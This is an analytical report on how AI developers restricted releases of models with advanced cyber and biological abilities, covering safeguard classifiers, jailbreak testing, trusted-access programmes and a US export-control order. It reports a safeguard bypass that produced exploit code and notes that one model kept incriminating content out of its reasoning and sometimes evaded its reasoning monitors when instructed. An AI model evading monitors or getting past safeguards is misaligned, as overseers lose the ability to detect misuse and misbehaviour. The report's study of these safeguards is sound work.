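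On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

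The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos's risks later than its own policy required. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

Anthropic set no end date for the head start. According to Carlini and colleagues, it wanted defenders to begin securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Outside estimates suggested that they had only months. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor gave defenders about six months before open-weight models caught up, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author has a fiancé at Anthropic. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones. Anthropic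 thought that defending the world's software might take years, so it can't have expected its partners to finish before similar models spread.

Anthropic made general release conditional on better safeguards rather than on a number of repairs. That was probably the only workable condition, because by 22 May maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down. On the same day, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

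Early in June, Anthropic expanded the project to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. On 9 June, 18 days after saying that nobody's safeguards were good enough, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) highlighted how quickly the company moved from a model limited to a few organisations to a public version.

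The public model, Fable 5, uses classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, which a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead. The partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards. Defenders therefore keep their advantage over other Claude users for as long as the safeguards work.

Anthropic had some evidence that the safeguards would withstand attacks. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way to defeat them without finding one, although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic did not explain how much of this evidence it had on 22 May, so it is hard to tell whether the company met its standard in those 18 days or relaxed it.

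A US export-control order interrupted the release later in June, but Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement afterwards. Limited access began as an emergency measure and is now part of how Anthropic sells its models. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and Glasswing's members are moving to one of them.

### Publicity and favoured firms

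Critics said that withholding the model was good advertising. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Some evidence supports this view. Schneier and David Lie point out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. Anthropic had also not published how often Mythos reported flaws that didn't exist.

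But these points concern finding flaws, and Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to exploit them. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from AISI, which has no product to sell, also describes the model as a step up.

Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agrees in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but expects that the caution was warranted in this case. He found the public fix for one of the flaws Anthropic had described and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. Anthropic surely benefited from the attention, but it also gave up nine weeks of general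 sales of its best model, which makes it less likely that it invented the danger for publicity.

The charge of favouritism is harder to dismiss. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over rivals as well as help their customers. A bank on the list could protect itself before its competitors could. The credits also introduced large companies to a model they would later have to pay for.

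A repair by Microsoft or Apple protects an enormous number of people outside Glasswing, and Schneier and Lie agree that it is sensible to start with the largest vendors. They object that one private company decides which infrastructure gets protection first, while people who depend on a hospital or a power grid have no say. Large vendors also know little about medical devices, factory controllers or the software of regional banks. An attacker who knows such a system might use the model more effectively than Anthropic's engineers could.

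Schneier and Lie therefore want wider access for academics and specialists in neglected fields, with funding to use it. This would protect more kinds of software, but each new partner could leak access, and a company can supervise 50 partners more easily than 200. MindStudio, an AI software vendor, mentions an unauthorised group on Discord that had access to Mythos.

Anthropic's choice of partners was reasonable, but its way of choosing them would be a poor model for the future. In its announcement, Anthropic gave only a broad criterion for the additional organisations, that they build or maintain critical software infrastructure. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from organisations it turned down.

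### The Astra decision

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of new test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not yet meet its new security controls.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing the release of one of its models because of cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

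OpenAI then had to guard against attackers using Astra and against Astra attacking something on its own. Because Astra could do the latter even inside the company, OpenAI encrypted the stored versions of the model, tested it in isolated environments and monitored all work in which it used tools. New versions had to pass an alignment test before staff could use them, and each then went through a period of restricted use. To guard against misuse by attackers, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and tested its own safeguards with new rounds of attacks.

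On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, declared the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later. There was therefore no period when OpenAI had publicly rated the model Critical but not yet decided whether it could be released safely. The precautions had started at least 27 days before the release, so the decision was less hurried than the two-day gap suggests.

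The public version of GPT-6 Astra was for defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems, and OpenAI blocked advanced abilities such as creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got those abilities first, and other approved defenders were to get them later through OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme.

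OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT might only have to review an action before continuing, but a task running through a programmer's own software would stop. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also keep some agencies and businesses from using Astra to repair their systems.

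Outsiders could check only part of the case for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Irregular, a security laboratory. Irregular found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to many hardened systems, so the rating rests mainly on tests by OpenAI's experts, who withheld the product names because some of the flaws might not have been fixed yet. This is not very troubling, because a mistake would have led to too much caution.

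The judgement that the safeguards were sufficient matters more and is harder to check. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used an internal report to make its recommendation, as did the company's leaders to make their decision, but the public has only a summary. OpenAI is right that some of the details could help attackers, but an independent reviewer could read such a report in confidence and publish an opinion on it.

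OpenAI uses monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It reported that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, which weakens OpenAI's case for release. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

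Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations to warn that a lack of failures in these tests does not establish that the model will be reliable in other settings. This limitation already applied when OpenAI decided to release the model.

Astra's delay gave OpenAI time to build safeguards, but it gave defenders almost no head start. OpenAI released the public version and the testers' version at the same time, and most defenders had to wait longer for the advanced abilities. By September the lack of a head start mattered less than it would have in April, because about 200 organisations already had access to a Mythos model.

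### What a head start would achieve in biology

A guest in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes cybersecurity as a race in which attackers try to use a flaw before defenders can find it, fix it and distribute the repair. A head start helps defenders because the flaws they repair stay fixed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in important software and that the partners with access to it repair 30 a week. After 26 weeks they have repaired 780. When attackers then get an equally good model, it finds only the remaining 220, so the benefit of restricting access continues after the restriction ends.

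Withholding a model with dangerous biological ability would mostly reduce risk only while the restriction lasted. Suppose general access to the model would add 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophic attack. Withholding it for six months would avoid about 0.05 points, which is well worthwhile if the catastrophe is large enough. But after release, the annual risk would be as high as if the company had never waited, unless someone had used the delay to build defences.

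Those defences are slow to build. A vaccine is the nearest thing to a software patch, and regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was unusually fast, and scientists knew which virus they were fighting. Nobody could prepare a vaccine against every agent that a model might help someone design.

Biological defenders would also be in danger if they copied Glasswing's partners, who used the model to find as many software flaws as possible. A software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the repair, but a laboratory that used a model to look for possible new weapons would produce knowledge that stayed dangerous until somebody had a countermeasure, which might take years. Biological defenders would do better to work on protections that don't depend on knowing the agent, such as faster outbreak detection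 and better protective equipment.

DNA order screening is an exception, because the makers of screening software can update it. If testers found before a release that a model could help dangerous orders get past the software, they could warn its makers privately. SecureBio already tests models for this ability, including Astra. A head start of a few weeks could be useful, although it would do nothing about sellers that don't screen their orders.

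SecureBio has also published proposals for handling a biological equivalent of Mythos. SecureBio calls the early access in April an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. It wants the US government to require independent biological tests of any model that it buys or deploys. Developers that submit their models for testing and address the risks would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio also wants a national standard under which unverified users would not get advanced biological abilities by default.

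These measures don't include early access for public health agencies, which could probably do more with early notice of the test results than with the model itself. If they learned that a coming model was much better at one kind of dangerous work, they could review their stocks of protective equipment and check whether their laboratories could identify an unusual outbreak. Vaccine developers and screening companies would have more use for the model. Schneier and Lie's case for including specialists applies here too, because the people who understand a particular weakness in public health may work for a small laboratory or a local health department.

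When Anthropic released Fable 5, it planned to give a small number of life scientists trusted access to the model without its biology safeguards, so that they could speed up medical research. Glasswing had a different purpose, which was to make the model less dangerous to release. The biology programme is worthwhile because it reduces how much the safeguards hold back research, but it doesn't make them safer to remove for everyone.

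Other parts of the Mythos and Astra decisions would also work well for biological risks. OpenAI's controls on who could use Astra internally would help protect a biologically dangerous model from theft. OpenAI also acted because it could not rule out the danger, an approach that suits biology even better because proof is harder to get. General release with some abilities blocked is already in use. In April, Anthropic thought that the risk from novel biological weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. Two months later it was less confident, and at launch Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model.

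A biological restriction has no natural end date, because there is no backlog of repairs to finish. The developer could relax it when its safeguards got better at separating legitimate research from dangerous work, or when public health defences had improved. Neither improvement follows a schedule, so the restriction could hinder honest researchers for years. Publishing the weights would be especially hard to justify, because the developer would give up its safeguards before anything had replaced them.

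OpenAI has begun to prepare for a model that reaches its Critical biological threshold. It is developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards. At a two-day workshop, 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders helped it extend the list of safeguards it is considering. An early start should help, because OpenAI had to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the cyber safeguards.

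## Testing the safeguards a release depends on

When a company releases a dangerous model with some abilities blocked, the blocks have to work. Because Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

### One model in two forms

Testing one model under two sets of safeguards gives a rough measure of how much the stricter set reduces its usefulness to ordinary users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1, which has the stricter safeguards, scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work. Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%, so the safeguards probably explain most of the gap. When they stopped Fable during a cybersecurity task, an older model completed it.

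Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 inside Claude Security, a product that searches a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches for people to review. The customer benefits from the model's ability without getting open-ended access to it.

### What happens to a request

If a user asks Fable 5.1 to write an exploit, the model may decline because Anthropic trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers provide a separate check. According to SC Media, Fable 5 first screens the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request) for signs of misuse, then applies a classifier.

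Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. It also blocks high-risk dual-use work, such as writing exploits, although security professionals do such work legitimately every day. It allows many low-risk dual-use requests but blocks a large fraction. It intends to allow ordinary defensive work, such as debugging and installing patches.

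The exploit request is in the high-risk group, so the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Biology requests go to Claude Opus 5. A user the classifier wrongly flags therefore gets a weaker answer instead of none. But the fallback protects the public only if the weaker model is less dangerous, so the developer has to test that model too.

Anthropic blocks some low-risk requests on purpose, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. If an attacker gets slightly past the boundary, the model helps only with something that was probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

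Classifiers can miss an attacker who spreads a project over many innocent-looking requests, so someone also has to examine the requests together. In June, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. It uses the records to look for new attacks and find harmless requests that the classifiers blocked.

Business customers disliked this, so Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the records on the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer also does any human review. That should help catch a rogue employee, but it is a weak check on an organisation that is itself misusing the model. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention. Anthropic has no records of that use to search, so it has temporarily given up part of this protection.

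### Who gets trusted access

Some people need the blocked abilities for their work. Trusted access lets them apply for looser safeguards by showing who they are and what they do.

Anthropic has separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Its Cyber Verification Program is for people and organisations doing defensive security work. It first covered Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less powerful lines, and later Mythos as well. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development. All other safeguards stay on, so a biologist approved for the programme can't use it to get help with hacking. Anthropic developed the life-science programme with the US government, and when it launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations had access to the model.

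*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two tiers of OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer restrictions, for tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, for teams whose authorised work includes writing exploits. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, restricts what they may use the models for, monitors them and requires legal attestations. Since September, people with individual accounts have also had to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful.

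The tiers differ most in how many requests for advanced security work the models complete, by OpenAI's measurements:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the outside screening of requests, but this made almost no difference here because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 Sol itself to refuse such requests, and it refused nearly all of them. OpenAI deliberately trained most of these refusals out of GPT-5.6-Cyber, so safety depends much more on choosing and monitoring the users.

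OpenAI is more careful still with GPT-6 Cyber. It first gave the model to a small group from Daybreak Red, and Bot Mutiny reports that it plans to include the programme's other customers later. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the slow start to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI also gives controlled access to partner firms that work for other organisations. This leaves fewer accounts to supervise, but a partner that holds details of many clients' unrepaired flaws is a more attractive target for thieves.

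Daybreak is for security work, so its checks would be a poor way to choose users for GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's life-science model. Someone with good reasons to test a bank's network may have no good reason to ask about viruses.

### How a vetted account could still be misused

An identity check shows who opened an account, but not what that person will do later or who else will use the login. A thief could take over the account, an employee could use it for a private project, or an applicant could lie about the purpose of the work. One of Anthropic's September cases involved a platform that served dozens of scientists, so checking the platform's operator would not have identified the person making each request.

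Even a small risk per account adds up. Suppose 200 organisations each give 20 people access, and each of the 4,000 accounts has a one in 1,000 chance of being stolen or seriously misused in a year. The company should then expect about four such cases a year.

A model with fewer restrictions may also do something its honest user never asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase the risks from misuse and misalignment. It advises Daybreak customers to run the models in isolated environments and to use a setting that lets an automatic reviewer block risky actions.

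In biology, trusted access is much better at keeping out novices than at preventing the harm CB-2 describes. A novice will struggle to pass as a virologist, but a trained scientist with a real laboratory would pass the checks and could do the most with the model. The company still needs to restrict some of these scientists' requests and monitor the rest.

### What safeguard tests have found

Before relying on safeguards, a developer should know how often harmful requests get through, how much expert effort a bypass (or "jailbreak") takes, how quickly it can find and repair a failure, and how well it protects the model's weights. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range.

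With its classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, although nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. An outside partner then sent it single harmful requests, both on their own and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

If testers send n independent harmful requests and none gets through, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit is 1% after 300 requests and 0.1% after 3,000. It applies to real attacks only if the test requests resemble what attackers would send, and attackers can invent techniques that aren't on a public list.

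The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 hours that outsiders spent on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. If success were equally likely in every hour, this result would be compatible with one universal jailbreak about every 330 hours. A team of 25 people working full-time works 1,000 hours in a week. Hours from better testers should also count for more, so the UK AI Security Institute's progress in a short test outweighs the reassurance from those 1,000 hours.

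Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* predicts that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks of the company's safeguards eventually. The company aims to make them so hard to develop that it can detect and stop an attack before anyone uses one widely. For Fable 5.1, it commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated tests from the security company Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

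The best evidence on repairing safeguards comes from the bypass report that led to the US government's June order. Anthropic took about two weeks to train a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Two weeks is fairly quick for fixing a narrow bypass, but too slow if attackers are already using a universal one. Anthropic has since said it will begin countermeasures against the most severe bypasses as soon as it confirms their severity, and is creating a team to watch for reports around the clock.

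That timing starts when someone reports a jailbreak. An attacker who finds one has no reason to report it, so the time before the company discovers it matters at least as much, and that depends on monitoring. Training the next model can also undo repairs, so OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. It also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

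Companies need a way to decide which failures to repair first. Anthropic's draft severity scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could put it to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. Staff can raise the resulting level but can't lower it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

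This is sensible for one old flaw, but the scale's baseline rises as other companies' models improve, the same problem that can keep a capability threshold from ever blocking a model. If every company's model were equally good at hacking, even a jailbreak that unlocked all of those abilities would get a low score.

Protection of the model's weights has the least published evidence of these safeguards, although stealing the weights would make the others useless. OpenAI isolates and encrypts Astra, which should help, but listing these protections doesn't show whether a skilled attacker could defeat them. Someone could also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Fable's classifiers also screen for large-scale distillation attempts.

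A developer also has to use these results to estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent, and the share of attackers stopped can be misleading. Suppose 95 of 100 attackers are novices and the safeguards stop them all, while five are experts and half of them get through. The safeguards stop 97.5% of attackers, but if each expert could do 20 times as much harm as a novice, the safeguards prevent only about 74% of the harm.

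### The cost to legitimate users

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. Blocking the questions gave programmers and lawyers the model sooner, but most of the burden fell on doctors, students and biologists. Constantin reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

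The classifier follows written rules that Anthropic calls its constitution. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, and since then people can usually get Fable's help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork.

Professional researchers gained much less, because Fable still hands over dual-use questions, including those about molecular design. Such questions are difficult for Anthropic to handle because making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying components of snake venom.

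The 85% figure measures how many fewer questions the new classifier stops. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether dangerous questions now get through more often.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals were also meeting high refusal rates across leading models. In September, Anthropic narrowed Fable's cyber safeguards, allowing it to look for flaws in source code but not to write exploits. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said the interruptions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.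 If frustrated users move to a model with weaker safeguards, strict blocks may protect the public less than the tests suggest.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Better classifiers will reduce these drawbacks, but when misuse is rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier stops are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones would stop 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones each day.

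If 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that stops 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones would stop 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the 10,098 requests it stops would be harmful.

In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly stops, then:

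harmful share of blocked requests = pc ÷ [pc + (1 − p)f]

Each row below makes one change to the example.

| Change | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 85% fewer harmless requests stopped | 99 | 1,500 | 6% |
| A second check clears 90% of the harmless requests and 1% of the harmful ones | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
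| The classifier wrongly stops one harmless request in 10,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| One request in 100 is harmful | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

In this example, a cut as large as Anthropic's would mean about 8,500 fewer harmless requests blocked per day, but 94% of the remaining blocks would still be mistakes.

Anthropic reported in June that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved any fallback. The Hacker News points out that this isn't a false-positive rate, because it includes requests that Anthropic meant to block. If real misuse is rare, though, nearly all the sessions with a fallback belonged to people who intended no harm, including professionals doing legitimate dual-use work. The blocks also fell unevenly, so a biologist at launch would have met them constantly even though someone drafting contracts might never have met one.

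Looking at whole accounts rather than single requests helps with the base-rate problem. In the example, an ordinary user who sends 100 harmless requests will trigger about one block, while someone who sends 100 harmful ones will trigger about 99. The second person has a 63% chance of getting at least one request through, if the attempts are independent, but the blocks will make the account easy to spot. However, the account of a professional who tests clients' networks would look the same, and the company can tell the two apart only if it knows who its users are.

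A company can also choose to block more harmless requests in order to catch more harmful ones. Suppose a wider safety margin raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 99% to 99.9%, and the share of harmless requests blocked from 1% to 5%. Over ten days, the service would block nine more harmful requests and about 400,000 more harmless ones. Few people would accept that to prevent nine attempts at ordinary computer crime. It would be easier to defend if one of the nine could have led to an epidemic, especially if most of the 400,000 still got a useful answer from the fallback model.

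## When governments can review or stop a release

AI companies decide how many harmless requests to block and whether their safeguards are good enough. In June 2026, the US government overruled Anthropic's decision on Fable 5's safeguards three days after the company released the model to the public.

### The June 2026 export-control order

The dispute began with a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the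 United States or worked for Anthropic.

The department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to SecureBio. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

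The government explained its position mostly through officials' comments. In Axios' *Scoop*, one official said that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, report that Lutnick's letter also cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere deploying the models.

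Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws were minor and already known. It later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The company argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, nobody could release a frontier model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

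Anthropic has the stronger argument, but its test showed only that other models could do what Fable 5 did in the report. It did not rule out the bypass producing something worse. Officials had some reason to worry about a bypass that appeared within three days of launch. But their order was a poor remedy, because a bypass works equally well for an American criminal. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to repair software.

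Many people suspected a political motive. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, who couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had provoked the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (Stratfor, 2026) attributes that decision to pressure from the administration. So Anthropic was not the only target, although it was the only one to receive a legal order.

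The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested it, the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. It also promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research.

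Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, so the government was evidently more worried about who could use a model than about how well it refused. What the 18 days achieved is unclear. If CAISI thought as highly of the old safeguards as Anthropic reported, the new classifier did not make the model much safer. The government has not said whether it used the time to harden its own systems.

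### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a specified activity. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

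US export law covers sending technology abroad and also "deemed exports", which are releases of technology to a foreign national inside the United States. A model's weights are plausibly technology in this sense, so the Commerce Department has a good case for controlling which of Anthropic's employees can handle them. But ordinary users receive only answers to their requests, not the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds little support for treating that exchange as a release. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release if it doesn't reveal the technology, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology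 remotely. The bill suggests that existing law does not cover such use.

Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. But programmers can also, with great effort, reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, and the rules expressly exclude that version from deemed exports. Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool is itself controlled technology. That might justify restricting such answers, but it would not justify stopping a translator in Madrid from using the model at all, unless the safeguards were so weak that anyone could get those answers.

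The US Constitution may also limit when the government can restrict a release. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats restrictions on publishing a model or offering access to it as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it takes place, which American courts rarely allow.

One company sued over the order on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the statute's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and whether he had judged every company's models by the same standard. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken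 place and that the law required none.

### What current rules require

Apart from export controls, no rule in the table lets an American official stop a release in advance.

| Rule | What it requires for these two risks | Who decides | Power to stop a release in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing compulsory; early government access to models with advanced cyber abilities | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify | No |
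| CAISI agreements | Nothing compulsory; government tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | The developer decides whether to take part and whether to release | No |
| US export controls | A licence, if Commerce demands one | The Commerce Department | Yes in practice, on disputed legal grounds |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report with each release, and reports of serious incidents | The developer; the state attorney general can seek fines | No |
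| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The developer; the state attorney general can seek fines | No |
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |

Trump signed the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ten days before Lutnick's letter. Under the order, officials develop a classified test of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Trump could not have imposed one without authority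 from Congress.

Officials finished the framework's details in early August but showed them only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). They had still not published them by 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers.

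The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left, both describe the nominally voluntary scheme as licensing in practice. Kessler's testimony supports this view. He told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's procedure. Companies that have seen a competitor lose its best model for 18 days will probably follow it.

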